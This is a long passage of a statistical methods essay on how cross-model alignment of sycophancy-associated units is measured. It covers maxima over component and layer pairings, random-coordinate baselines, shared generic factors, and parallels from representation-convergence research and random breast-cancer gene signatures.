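$$a_1 = \frac{s+e_1}{\sqrt2},\quad a_2 = \frac{t+e_2}{\sqrt2},\quad b_1 = \frac{t+e_3}{\sqrt2},\quad b_2 = \frac{s+e_4}{\sqrt2}.$$

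$s$ ranks first in model A and $t$ ranks first in model B. The components $a_1$ and $b_1$ have nothing in common, so pairing PC1 with PC1 gives a correlation of 0. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ gives 0.5, as does pairing $a_2$ with $b_1$. The maximum over the four pairings is therefore 0.5 and the average is 0.25. Here the maximum better describes what the models share.

Averaging all four pairings looks like a cautious alternative, but it behaves oddly:

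| Relation between the two models | PC1 with PC1 | Best of four | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical components, same order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Identical components, opposite order | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Same plane, rotated by 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Half-shared factors, opposite order | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Two identical models average only 0.50, because a component that matches its counterpart perfectly cannot also match the other component. A rotated copy averages higher than an exact one. The same constraint applies to real data because components within a model are uncorrelated. If one pairing reaches 0.958, each of the two pairings that share a component with it can reach at most $\sqrt{1-0.958^2} \approx 0.29$.

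Taking the maximum correlation is a legitimate way to test whether some leading component of A corresponds to some leading component of B, as long as the researchers fix the list of pairings before they see the correlations and give the random sets the same four chances, as Wang and colleagues did. Their comparison may even understate the advantage of the behaviour-associated sets. If those sets have one dominant pairing while random sets have four middling ones, choosing among pairings helps the random sets more once the order of components is right.

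The maximum is less suitable for identifying which factor the models share, because it contains no information about the labels. Suppose $s$ separates sycophantic from truthful replies and $t$ tracks the length of the reply. If the pairing for $s$ correlates at 0.5 and the one for $t$ at 0.8, the top-two score is 0.8, which reflects length rather than sycophancy. Wang and colleagues interpret the highest-scoring pairing as "a leading behavioral coordinate" that matches even when its position changes. In ACT, the first component is on average almost perpendicular to the classifier's direction, so supporting that interpretation requires checking which component produced the maximum and how well it separates the labels.

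### Why the rule cannot explain the gap between ACT and NOC

The random sets score 0.266 in ACT and 0.495 in NOC. Both scores use the same four-way rule, set sizes and 6,678 records, so none of these alone can explain the 0.229 gap. The gap must depend on some difference between contributions and activations.

The rule could still magnify such a difference. If two spaces have the same average correlation over the four pairings, the one with the more uneven pairings will have the higher maximum. The mean of four non-negative numbers is at least a quarter of the largest and at most equal to it, so the four NOC correlations average between 0.124 and 0.495, and the four ACT correlations between 0.067 and 0.266. These ranges overlap, so random NOC sets may align no better on average over the four pairings and only have one pairing with a high correlation. With sampling noise near 0.012, though,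 an uneven pattern of that size would be a real property of the models.

The other random scores are consistent with this. Primary CCA, which also reports a best match, is 0.667 for random sets in ACT and 0.817 in NOC. The two scores that average over whole charts barely differ between the spaces. Mean CCA is 0.222 in ACT and 0.233 in NOC, and the full-chart score is 0.215 in ACT and 0.234 in NOC. One strongly shared direction would produce this pattern, because in a chart with 40 components, raising a single correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.01 to the average and 0.4 to the maximum.

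Wang and colleagues correctly attribute the 0.495 to both the rule and shared factors, but the two effects are not additive. The rule has an appreciable effect here only because the models share something that makes one pairing better than the others.

### Less visible choices

Taking absolute values is also a form of selection. It picks the better of two orientations for each pairing, so the top-two score is the largest of eight signed correlations. This choice is harmless because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, but it gives even a single pairing a positive chance level, since noise of either sign counts as agreement.

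The choice of token window can add more candidates. Wang and colleagues' robustness checks include four places from which to take a coordinate's values: the complete response, the region where the behaviour begins, a window centred on the event, and a window of fixed length before it. They present these as ways to test whether the result depends on the window. If a researcher instead ran all four and reported the best one, each model pair would have 16 candidates, or 32 if the researcher also tried both ACT and NOC. Many of these candidates would be nearly identical, which reduces the effective number, but the random sets would still need the same 32 chances.

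Searching over layers can add far more candidates than searching over windows. Studies that compare models layer by layer often report the best-matching pair of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024 possible pairs. The 23-model study avoids this search in its alignment scores by pooling each model's selected coordinates from all layers.

CCA goes furthest, since primary CCA is the maximum over all weighted sums of A's components and all weighted sums of B's components. The number of candidates is infinite, so the formula with $\log M$ doesn't apply directly, and the number of components takes the place of $M$. For independent data with $k_A$ and $k_B$ components, the largest canonical correlation is roughly

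$$\rho_1 \approx \frac{\sqrt{k_A}+\sqrt{k_B}}{\sqrt n}$$

when both ranks are small compared with $n$. Two charts of rank 25 would score about 0.12 over 6,678 records, where a single pairing would score about 0.01. The search thus multiplies the chance level by twelve and still leaves it far below the 0.817 of the random NOC sets. Wang and colleagues warn that CCA "selects the most favorable linear combination", and they describe the first pair as optimised by chance. The warning is sound, but with this many records most of the 0.817 must be variation that the random sets really share.

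### Remedies

The most general remedy is to repeat the selection inside every random draw, as the matched-size control does when it tries all four mappings again. Westfall and Young described this method, called maxT, in 1993 for experiments that run many tests at once. For the top-two score of one model pair, each of 999 draws contributes only its largest correlation across the pairings. The add-one p-value is then calculated from the number of these maxima that equal or exceed the observed maximum.

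A common mistake is to choose the best of the four pairings in the real data and then compare it with random values for that pairing alone, which gives the real set four chances to score high and each random set only one. If the pairings are independent and each exceeds a threshold 5% of the time by chance, the best of the four exceeds it $1 - 0.95^4 = 18.5\%$ of the time.

The same 999 maxima can also test each pairing separately. Suppose the observed correlations are 0.62, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.08. If 9 of the maxima reach 0.62, the first pairing has a corrected p-value of 0.01. If 150 reach 0.31, the second has a corrected p-value of 0.151. Without the correction, the second pairing might look significant, because its p-value would be 0.041 if only 40 of its own random values reached 0.31.

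Researchers can also split the records. They fit PCA and choose the pairing on one half, then apply those components and that pairing to the other half and report its correlation. In the 23-model study, both replies to a user's message would have to go into the same half, because most messages occur in two records and could otherwise appear in both halves. Researchers need to follow the same procedure for the random sets.

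Splitting the records removes only the part of the selection effect that comes from noise. In the example with mean 0.30 and spread 0.15, the chosen pairing would still average about 0.45 in the second half, because its advantage is real. A split would therefore change the top-two score over 6,678 records very little. It would affect CCA more, because the fitted weights can fit noise in every component. If the random primary CCA of 0.817 stayed near 0.8 on new records, that would confirm the shared variation is real.

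Fixing the pairing in advance removes the selection. The simplest way is to always pair PC1 with PC1, but this gives a score of 0 in the example where two models share both factors in opposite order. A better way is to choose one component in each model by a criterion that does not involve the other model, such as the strongest correlation with the sycophancy label. Selecting by label can still create some agreement between the models.

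The last option is to publish all four correlations. For 253 model pairs, this means 1,012 numbers, which fit in four heatmaps. High values for PC1 with PC1 and PC2 with PC2 would show that the models agree on the order, high values for the other two pairings would show that they swap it, and four similar values would suggest a rotation. A single summary without any selection is also available:

$$R = \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_{i,j\in\{1,2\}} \operatorname{corr}(z_{A,i},z_{B,j})^2}.$$

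$R^2$ equals 1 when the components are identical, in either order, and when the plane is rotated by 45°. It equals 0.5 for the half-shared factors. Because the components within each model are uncorrelated, $R^2$ is the average of the two squared canonical correlations between the planes, so neither order nor rotation affects it.

### Maxima over layers

Researchers have examined the selection effect most closely in the debate about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common model of reality, even if one network processes images and another text. To measure this, they ran matched images and captions through vision and language models, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and reported the highest score. Larger models tend to have more layers,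 so there are also more comparisons that could produce a high score.

Gröger and colleagues tested how much this matters with two artificial models whose layers consist of independent random numbers. They scored layers by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers agree on which inputs are similar to each other. With centred data matrices $X$ and $Y$, its linear version is

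$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each layer had eight times as many units as there were inputs, a setting in which even two unrelated layers score about 0.89. The researchers increased the number of layers per model from 2 to 128, and thus the number of layer pairs from 4 to 16,384. The highest score rose with depth although the models had nothing in common.

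Their remedy is maxT with shuffled records in place of random coordinates. They shuffle the order of one model's inputs, recompute the score for every layer pair, and keep the highest. All layers receive the same shuffle. This detail preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so ten nearly identical layers count as roughly one candidate. With a separate shuffle for each layer, they would count as ten. From the observed maximum $T$ and the shuffled maxima, the researchers find the 95th percentile $\tau$ and compute a calibrated score,

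$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With $\tau = 0.50$, an observed maximum of 0.60 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1. In the artificial models, this calibrated score did not change with depth. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated results. Each unrelated pair has up to a 5% chance of passing its own threshold, so about 800 of 16,384 such pairs could pass.

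They then calibrated the scores of 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its score.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs still aligned better than chance at the 5% level, so calibration left some alignment. Most had a p-value near 0.002, the lowest possible with the 500 shuffles used for these tests. For CKA, calibration removed most of the increase in alignment with model capability. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but show little convergence in their overall geometry.

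In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) use the same procedure with different scores. They apply one shuffle to all layers, take the maximum again in every draw and rescale the result. One of their scores is the overlap between minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all inputs. This overlap keeps rising with model capacity after calibration, so they argue that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to a global structure of relations, and that it weakens only when the distances must also agree.

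Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, it turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85. The trend kept its sign when they instead calibrated CKA at two fixed layers, one in the middle of the model and one at the end. They attribute the reversal to the chance level of the maximum, which grows with a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activity varies appreciably. They could predict the drop from each model's features alone.

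In an invented example of how a reversal can happen, layer P carries the real alignment, and layer Q has a high effective dimension and therefore a high chance level.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer P, score | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Layer P, chance threshold | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Layer Q, score | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Layer Q, chance threshold | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Layer P calibrated by itself | 0.38 | 0.44 |
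| Maximum calibrated | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The observed maximum comes from layer P in both models, but the shuffled maximum comes from layer Q, so the threshold for the maximum is approximately Q's threshold. As the model grows, P's score rises by 0.05 and the threshold set by Q rises by 0.10. The calibrated maximum therefore falls even though the alignment at P has increased.

maxT is still a valid test. If no layer pair is related, the observed maximum exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. The problem arises when researchers treat the calibrated maximum as an amount of alignment and compare it across models of different sizes. Gröger and colleagues' results for the corrected version of CKA also come from calibrated maxima, so they don't settle the dispute. Shi and colleagues' fixed-layer results are more informative about the trend because they involve no search over layers, but they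 cover only two choices of layer. Shi and colleagues claim only that global convergence remains an open question.

The objection is weak when applied to neighbour overlap. Two unrelated layers share on average $k/(n-1)$ of their $k$ nearest neighbours, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, whatever the layer's dimension. The threshold is therefore low in every layer, so calibration can hardly change the score, and the trend of 0.84 after calibration is expected. Spanning trees have an even lower chance level of $2/n$, or 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. Shi and colleagues criticise the spanning-tree result for a different reason. About 88% of the tree links that two models share connect an input to its nearest neighbour, so the score mostly repeats a local comparison.

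Researchers could combine the strengths of both approaches by putting the candidates on a common scale before choosing among them. They would compute how far each layer pair's score lies above that pair's chance level, take the maximum of these adjusted scores, and repeat both steps in every shuffle. In the invented example, layer P would be chosen in both models with a rising adjusted score, and the second round of shuffles would account for the search.

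The same difficulty can affect the top-two score when the null draws are random coordinates. All four pairings have the same chance level under shuffled records, but with random coordinates, PC1 with PC1 might typically reach 0.45 while PC2 with PC2 reaches only 0.10. A behaviour-associated set whose second components correlate at 0.40 would then look ordinary beside the random maxima, although no random set may come close to it on that pairing. Recording which pairing scores highest in each draw, and its score, would reveal such cases.

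## Factors that all models share, and why the baseline grows with set size

Both models in a comparison read the same 6,678 replies. A generic factor is any property of a reply that affects many units in both models. It makes those units rise and fall together, however the researchers chose them. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the random score of 0.495 to "broadly shared non-behavioral functional factors", but don't identify any.

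### What random units can both respond to

Passage length is an obvious candidate for a shared factor. Each value in the analysis is an average over the stance passage, and some units may be most active on its opening tokens. A unit with an activation of 5 on the first token and 1 on every later token averages 2.0 over a 4-token passage and 1.25 over a 16-token passage. A similar unit in another model also has higher averages on short passages, so the two units correlate even if neither is related to sycophancy.

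Topic can have the same effect. In any model with a unit that responds to digits, that unit will be active on replies about arithmetic and inactive on replies about smartphones. The content of the user's message can also influence the activations on the stance tokens, because the model processes the message before the reply. Most messages come with both a truthful and a sycophantic reply, so differences in topic are largely unrelated to the label.

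Other factors that models may share are the text's format (lists, quotation marks, exclamation marks), its share of rare words, and the overall size of the activations. If some texts produce larger activations throughout a layer, the absolute values of many of its units will rise together.

Wang and colleagues could test these candidates by correlating the first component of each random set with properties such as passage length and word frequency, but they don't report doing so. Shuffling one model's records would break the match between texts and remove all the correlations between models that these generic factors produce, so the factors raise the random baseline but not the chance level.

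### How a weak factor becomes a strong correlation

A generic factor can be barely noticeable in any single unit and still dominate the first component of a large set. Suppose every standardised coordinate in model A is a mixture of a factor $g_A$ and variation of its own,

$$x_j = \sqrt{c}\,g_A + \sqrt{1-c}\,e_j,$$

where $g_A$ and all the $e_j$ have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The share of a coordinate's variance that comes from the factor is $c$, which is also the correlation between any two coordinates in the model. Model B has the same structure with its own factor $g_B$, and the two factors correlate at $\varphi$.

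If all coordinates carry the factor equally, the first principal component is proportional to their sum. In a sum of $N$ coordinates, the factor's contributions add up to $N\sqrt{c}\,g_A$, with variance $N^2c$. The individual parts partly cancel, so their variance is only $N(1-c)$. The total variance is therefore $N\,(1+(N-1)c)$. The covariance between the sums of the two models is $N^2c\varphi$, and dividing it by the total variance gives the correlation:

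$$r_N = \varphi\,\frac{Nc}{1+(N-1)c}.$$

With $\varphi = 1$, this is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing, which gives the reliability of a test with $N$ questions when any two questions correlate at $c$. One answer is a poor measure of a pupil's ability, but the total over many questions is a much better one, because ability affects every answer while luck averages out.

The behaviour-associated sets have 66 coordinates on average. For $N = 66$ and $\varphi = 1$, a share of only $c = 0.0146$ is enough to produce the published 0.495. About 64 of the sum's variance then comes from the factor and 65 from everything else. A single coordinate from model A would correlate with a single coordinate from model B at 0.0146. Sampling noise over 6,678 records is typically about 0.012, so anyone who compared the models one pair of units at a time would probably miss the factor.

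Many other combinations of $\varphi$ and $c$ give 0.495 as well. The table compares two of them.

| Coordinates per set | $\varphi = 1$, $c = 0.0146$ | $\varphi = 0.6$, $c = 0.067$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 42 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 66 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 101 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a fit to the study's data, which include only one average per score. They show why a random baseline applies only to one set size. In the first column, the baseline rises from 0.38 for two sets of 42 coordinates, the smallest size in the study, to 0.60 for two sets of 101, the largest. For sets of different sizes, the expected correlation is the geometric mean of the two values, so a set of 42 and a set of 101 would correlate at 0.48. With 1,000 coordinates per model, random sets would score almost as high as the behaviour-associated sets,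 which scored 0.958, and the top-two score would be of little use.

Set size also affects comparisons between behaviours. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of search for repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, and found sets of 20 to 61 coordinates, with a mean of 37. With $\varphi = 1$ and $c = 0.0146$, random sets of 37 coordinates would correlate at 0.35. An alignment of 0.8 would therefore be further above the baseline for repetition than for sycophancy. The different texts used for repetition could also change $c$.

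Drawing random sets of several sizes can show which column is closer to the truth. As $N$ grows, the correlation levels off at $\varphi$, so a curve that flattens near 0.6 would mean that the two models' factors only partly agree. A second method needs only one set size. Two non-overlapping random sets from model A have exactly the same factor, so their correlation depends only on $c$. Dividing the between-model correlation by the geometric mean of the two models' within-model correlations gives $\varphi$. If the within-model correlations were both 0.825 and the between-model correlation were 0.495, $\varphi$ would be 0.6.

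### Unequal loadings and several factors

The published scores rule out the simplest version of this model, in which all coordinates carry one factor equally. Under that version, CCA could improve on the plain sum only slightly, by fitting noise, and primary CCA for random NOC sets would be about 0.5 rather than the published 0.817.

One possible reason is that units differ in their loadings, meaning how strongly they carry the factor. Suppose that 1% of all units share 90% of their variance with the factor and the rest share none. The average share is then 0.009, even lower than before. A random set of 66 units contains no unit that carries the factor in about 52% of draws, exactly one in 34%, and two or more in 14%. If each model's set contains two, the sets' first components correlate at 0.95. If one model's set contains none, the two sets share no variance.

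When each set contains one such unit, the two units correlate at 0.9 and CCA can find them. PCA does not tend to put them first, because all standardised units have the same variance and each of these two correlates with no other unit in its own set. Primary CCA would then be high while the top-two score stayed low, a difference in the same direction as that between 0.817 and 0.495. The baseline also varies greatly from draw to draw in this case.

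Random signs, by contrast, do not affect how well PCA recovers a shared factor. If half of the units rise with passage length and the other half fall, PCA gives the two halves weights of opposite signs, whereas a plain average of their activations would cancel the factor out. This matters for ACT, where a unit's sign is arbitrary.

The models probably share more than one generic factor. If random NOC charts had 40 components and shared only one direction, mean CCA would be about 0.08, mostly from noise, but the published value is 0.233. A single shared direction could explain that value only if the random charts had about four components, which seems unlikely because even the behaviour-associated charts in NOC have 12 or more.

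Sharing several factors can lower the top-two score, even though the models have more in common. If two factors are equally strong, any rotation of the two components explains the same amount of variance, and PCA may return a different rotation in each model. If the rotations differ by 45°, two factors that would each give a correlation of 0.495 when aligned give only 0.35 under the best pairing, while the canonical correlations stay at 0.495.

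How much the baseline grows with set size also depends on whether the features are standardised. If they are only centred, one high-variance unit can dominate the first component. The set then behaves more like a single unit, and adding ordinary units hardly changes the score.

### A shared denominator in NOC

In the one-factor model with $\varphi = 1$, the random scores of 0.266 in ACT and 0.495 in NOC correspond to shares of 0.0055 and 0.0146. A difference of less than one percentage point in shared variance could therefore explain the whole gap, and a small side effect of how NOC is computed might be enough to produce that difference.

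One such side effect could be the division by the layer's output. For each token, the NOC values of all units in a layer have the same denominator, the length of the layer's output vector. Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that ratios with a common denominator can correlate even if the quantities behind them are independent. For two numerators with relative variation $v_x$ and a denominator with relative variation $v_z$, all independent, the correlation of the ratios is approximately

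$$\frac{v_z^2}{v_x^2+v_z^2},$$

where relative variation means the standard deviation divided by the mean. If all three quantities vary equally, the ratios correlate at about 0.5.

A much smaller effect would be enough here. If the numerators have a relative variation of 1 and the output length has a relative variation of 0.12, two units in the same layer correlate at 0.014, close to the required 0.0146. For the effect to reach the baseline, the output lengths of different layers must also vary together, because a random set has units from many layers. They must also vary on the same records in both models, for example because certain kinds of text produce long output vectors everywhere.

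Division can also remove a generic factor, which should lower the baseline. The numerator and denominator are not independent, because the layer's output is the sum of its units' contributions. If a text doubles every activation in a layer, the output vector doubles too, and the NOC values don't change.

Wang and colleagues write only that models can share generic contribution factors, and they did not test whether the denominator raises the baseline. A test would be simple, because once the features are standardised, NOC differs from ACT only in using absolute values and dividing by the output length. NOC also multiplies each unit's values by the length of its outgoing weights, but standardisation removes this constant factor. Researchers could compute the random baseline for all four combinations, with and without each of the two remaining steps. If the division alone raised the baseline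 from about 0.27 to about 0.50, the common denominator would be the likely cause. If absolute values alone did so, the cause would more likely be the overall size of the activations.

The result would also affect how to read the behaviour-associated scores, because they have the same denominators as the random ones. Part of the increase in alignment from ACT to NOC could therefore have the same arithmetical origin. Wang and colleagues interpret that increase as a sign that contributions reveal a functional core that differs less between architectures.

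### Random gene signatures and breast cancer

Cancer researchers encountered a very similar problem and traced it to a specific factor. A gene expression signature is a set of genes whose activity, measured together, marks a biological process. In many studies, researchers derived a signature from an experiment on cells or animals, showed that it predicted breast cancer patients' survival, and concluded that the process was relevant to the human disease. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) asked in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* whether random genes would have predicted survival just as well.

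Their main data came from 295 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. For each signature, they computed the first principal component of its genes, split the patients at the median of that component, and compared survival in the two halves. They began with three signatures that have no plausible connection to cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the location of skin cells on the body, and social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with survival.

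They then tested larger collections, with these results:

| Genes tested | Associated with survival at $p < 0.05$ |
|---|---|
| Single genes | 26% |
| 1,890 signatures from all fields of biomedicine | 67% |
| Random signatures of the same sizes | 77% |
| Random signatures of more than 100 genes | over 90% |
| 1,000 random signatures of 714 genes, and 1,000 of 1,345 | 100% |

The rise with size is expected under the one-factor model, because the first component of a larger set of genes follows a common factor more closely.

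The main comparison was between each of 47 published breast cancer signatures and 1,000 random signatures of the same size. Of the 47, 42 were associated with survival, so the original findings mostly held up. But 11 had a weaker association than the median random signature, and only 18 beat 95% of the random ones. (The abstract says 28 failed to do so, but these counts imply 29.) The ordinary p-value tests whether a signature has any association with survival, and random genes usually have one too.

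The factor behind this is proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and dividing cells change the activity of thousands of genes. To measure proliferation without cancer data, Venet and colleagues took 36 samples of healthy tissue from 27 organs and selected the 131 genes, 1% of the total, whose activity correlated most strongly with PCNA, a standard marker of cell division. A tumour's proliferation index, which they call meta-PCNA, is the median activity of these genes.

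In the breast cancer data, 58% of all genes correlated significantly with the index. The more strongly a signature's first component correlated with the index, the better the signature predicted survival, and this relation accounted for 90% of the differences between the published signatures. When Venet and colleagues removed the index from every gene by linear regression, the signatures lost most of their association with survival, although a few remained strong predictors. To check whether regression had weakened the associations by damaging the data, they repeated it after shuffling the index among patients, and the associations remained.

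Other researchers had tried to exclude proliferation by deleting known cell-cycle genes from their signatures. Venet and colleagues tested this on a signature of embryonic stem cells. Deletion removed the genes most correlated with the index, but the remaining genes were still far more correlated with it than genes in general. Similarly, if a generic factor in a language model is spread thinly over most units, the units left after a deletion would still correlate with it. In the one-factor example with $c = 0.0146$, deleting half of a random set of 66 units lowers the expected correlation from 0.495 to 0.33.

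*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013) raises several objections to the analysis by Venet and colleagues. The three unrelated signatures had only modest effects, with death rates differing between the halves by factors of 1.8 to 2.4. Venet and colleagues also counted associations in either direction, whereas a biological hypothesis predicts one direction. Counting only associations in the predicted direction should halve the number of random successes. They tested the three signatures on only one group of patients, although a genuine signature should work in several.

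The point about direction is correct but changes little, because halving 77% still leaves about 38%, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Testing on independent patients protects against overfitting but not against a common factor like proliferation, which predicts survival in those patients too. Venet and colleagues repeated their broader analysis on a second group of patients and with relapse as the outcome. Between 45% and 67% of the 1,890 signatures were significant in each setting, and at most 40% of the published breast cancer signatures beat 95% of random ones. Comparisons of language models have the same weakness, since a factor like length will also vary in newly collected texts.

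*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) reports a more favourable result for the published signatures. By an empirical p-value, they were more significant than random signatures, most of which were not significant. When random gene sets supply the reference distribution, most random signatures must be non-significant, because only 5% of random sets can be in the top 5%. This supports Venet and colleagues' advice to judge a signature against random sets instead of by its ordinary p-value. The problem may extend beyond breast cancer, since *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks* cites work by Goh and Wong that found random signatures outperforming published ones in other diseases too.

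Venet and colleagues stress that they have not shown that proliferation drives breast cancer. They also do not dispute that the published signatures are useful to doctors, since a marker can predict survival accurately without explaining it. Similarly, a high alignment score in the 23-model study may be reproducible and still provide little information about sycophancy.

### Removing a shared factor

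Researchers can measure a known factor and subtract its effect, as Venet and colleagues did. For language models, they would regress each unit's values on covariates such as passage length and word frequency, keep the residuals, and repeat the PCA and the scoring for both kinds of set.

For two fixed components and one covariate $z$, the correlation after removal is the partial correlation

$$r_{AB\cdot z} = \frac{r_{AB}-r_{Az}\,r_{Bz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Az}^2)(1-r_{Bz}^2)}}.$$

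Suppose the best-matching components of two random sets correlate at 0.495, and each correlates with passage length at 0.6. Controlling for length leaves a correlation of $(0.495-0.36)/0.64 = 0.21$. If the behaviour-associated components correlated with length just as strongly, their score would fall only from 0.958 to 0.93. The gap between the two would grow from 0.46 to 0.72, which would be good evidence that length does not explain the alignment of the behaviour-associated sets.

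Regression removes only what the researchers measure, and only the part that follows the fitted curve. When they can't name the factor, they can estimate it by running PCA on a large random sample of units, then remove the leading components. These components may well include sycophancy, since half of the records are sycophantic replies and a difference between the two halves could affect many units. It is safer to estimate the components on neutral texts, such as encyclopaedia articles, and then remove the same weighted sums of units from the sycophancy data. Venet and colleagues took a similar precaution by building their index from healthy tissue.

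Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove the input texts' or images' own similarity structure instead of named covariates. Their method applies to scores such as CKA that compare two networks through their similarity matrices. Entry $(i,j)$ of such a matrix $K$ gives the similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$ inside a network. Two images that are similar pixel by pixel tend to be similar in the early layers of almost any network, which raises the score of unrelated networks. The researchers therefore compute a third matrix $K^0$ from the raw inputs and subtract its best-fitting multiple from each network's matrix,

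$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K^0, K\rangle}{\langle K^0, K^0\rangle},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and sums the products. For CKA, they then remove the negative eigenvalues of $dK$, because the score requires matrices without them, and compute the score as usual.

A small demonstration with 20 images compared the first layers of two image classifiers whose weights had been scrambled with random noise. Their CKA score was 0.99. A trained network and a version of it trained further on a similar task scored 0.95, so the scrambled networks looked more alike than the related ones. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

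In a larger experiment by Cui and colleagues, the correction helped mainly in the early layers, where they expected the input's own structure to matter most. They compared a network trained on one image collection with 50 networks trained on another, and tested whether each pair scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks in two ways, by adding strong noise to the weights and by shuffling the weights within each layer. With ordinary CKA in the fourth of eight blocks of layers, none of the 50 pairs passed this test against the networks with noisy weights, and 28% passed against those with shuffled weights. With the corrected version, all 50 passed against both kinds. From the fifth block on, almost none passed with either version.

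The method doesn't carry over directly to the four alignment scores of the 23-model study, which compare components rather than similarity matrices. It also needs a measure of similarity between raw inputs. Images can be compared by their pixels, but for text the researchers must choose a measure, such as the number of shared words, and each choice removes different input structure. Gröger and colleagues treat this kind of deconfounding as separate from their own shuffling of records, which leaves shared input structure in the calibrated score.

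All these methods can remove the behaviour together with the generic factor. Wang and colleagues used a model to extract the stance passages, and one of the examples they gave it is a flattering reply that starts "You make an incredibly brilliant point!" If sycophantic replies tend to contain more exclamation marks, a factor for exclamation marks also carries information about sycophancy. If that factor has a correlation of 0.5 with the sycophancy label, regressing it out removes 25% of the label's variance. A lower alignment score afterwards could mean that the models shared only a representation of punctuation, or that the correction removed part of their shared representation of sycophancy.

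The gene study faces the same difficulty. Suppose a mutation shortens patients' lives because it makes cells divide faster. A signature of that mutation would lose its association with survival once the researchers adjusted for proliferation, even though the mutation causes deaths. Regression can't distinguish a cause that works through proliferation from a marker that is only correlated with it.

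The preference pairs in the 23-model study allow a correction that carries less of this risk. When both replies to a message are available, researchers could take each unit's values on the two replies and subtract their average from each. If a unit has values of 5.0 and 4.0 on two replies about smartphones and 1.2 and 0.2 on two replies about astronomy, subtraction gives +0.5 and −0.5 for both pairs. The large difference between the topics disappears, but the difference between the replies stays. This removes whatever the two replies have in common, including the message itself, without researchers having to identify it. They would still need regression to remove differences in length or punctuation between the replies in a pair.

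Researchers should report the behaviour-associated and random scores with and without whichever correction they choose. They should also repeat the correction with the covariate shuffled across records, as Venet and colleagues did with their index. If the random baseline falls when the correction uses the real covariate but stays at 0.495 when it uses the shuffled one, the covariate accounts for part of the baseline.

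## Which question each kind of control answers

The behaviour-associated sets in NOC have a top-two score of 0.958, which researchers can compare with two baselines that test different null hypotheses. The first is the score after shuffling one model's records, which would be about 0.02. A higher score than this is evidence that the two models have something in common. The second baseline is the score of random coordinates, and exceeding it is evidence that the selected sets have more in common than other sets do.

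### Two kinds of null hypothesis

Statisticians who study sets of genes face the same choice. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) compares ways of testing whether a set of genes is related to a condition such as a disease. A gene is "differentially expressed" if its activity differs between, for example, patients and healthy people. The self-contained null hypothesis is that the set contains no such genes. The competitive null hypothesis is that such genes are no more common in the set than outside it. If they make up 30% of the set and 30% of all other genes, the self-contained hypothesis is false and the competitive one is true.

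In a comparison of language models, coordinates take the place of genes and records that of people. Permuting records tests the self-contained hypothesis that the selected sets have no association across the two models. Drawing random coordinates tests the competitive hypothesis that the selected sets align no better than other sets. Strictly, the random draw can also pick the selected coordinates, and *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis* calls the hypothesis that compares a set with all genes, including its own, the nested null hypothesis. The distinction hardly matters here, because a uniform draw almost never picks a selected coordinate.

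Goeman and Bühlmann recommend self-contained tests, partly because the meaning of a p-value depends on how it is computed. A low p-value computed by permuting people gives confidence that the association would appear again in new people, whereas one computed by sampling genes gives confidence only about new genes measured in the same people. On this basis, the developers of one gene-sampling method even claimed meaningful results from a single pair of subjects. The random-coordinate control has the same limitation. With 20 texts and 999 random draws, a behaviour-associated set could reach $p = 0.001$ and still do no better than random sets on 20 new texts. To cover both kinds of uncertainty, researchers would also have to resample the texts.

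Another reason is that genes in a set tend to be correlated. Goeman and Bühlmann simulated 500,000 gene sets in which no gene was differentially expressed, then applied a common competitive test that treats genes as independent. At a significance level of 0.001, the test should have rejected at most 0.1% of the sets, but it rejected 4.9% when the genes within a set had a correlation of 0.5.

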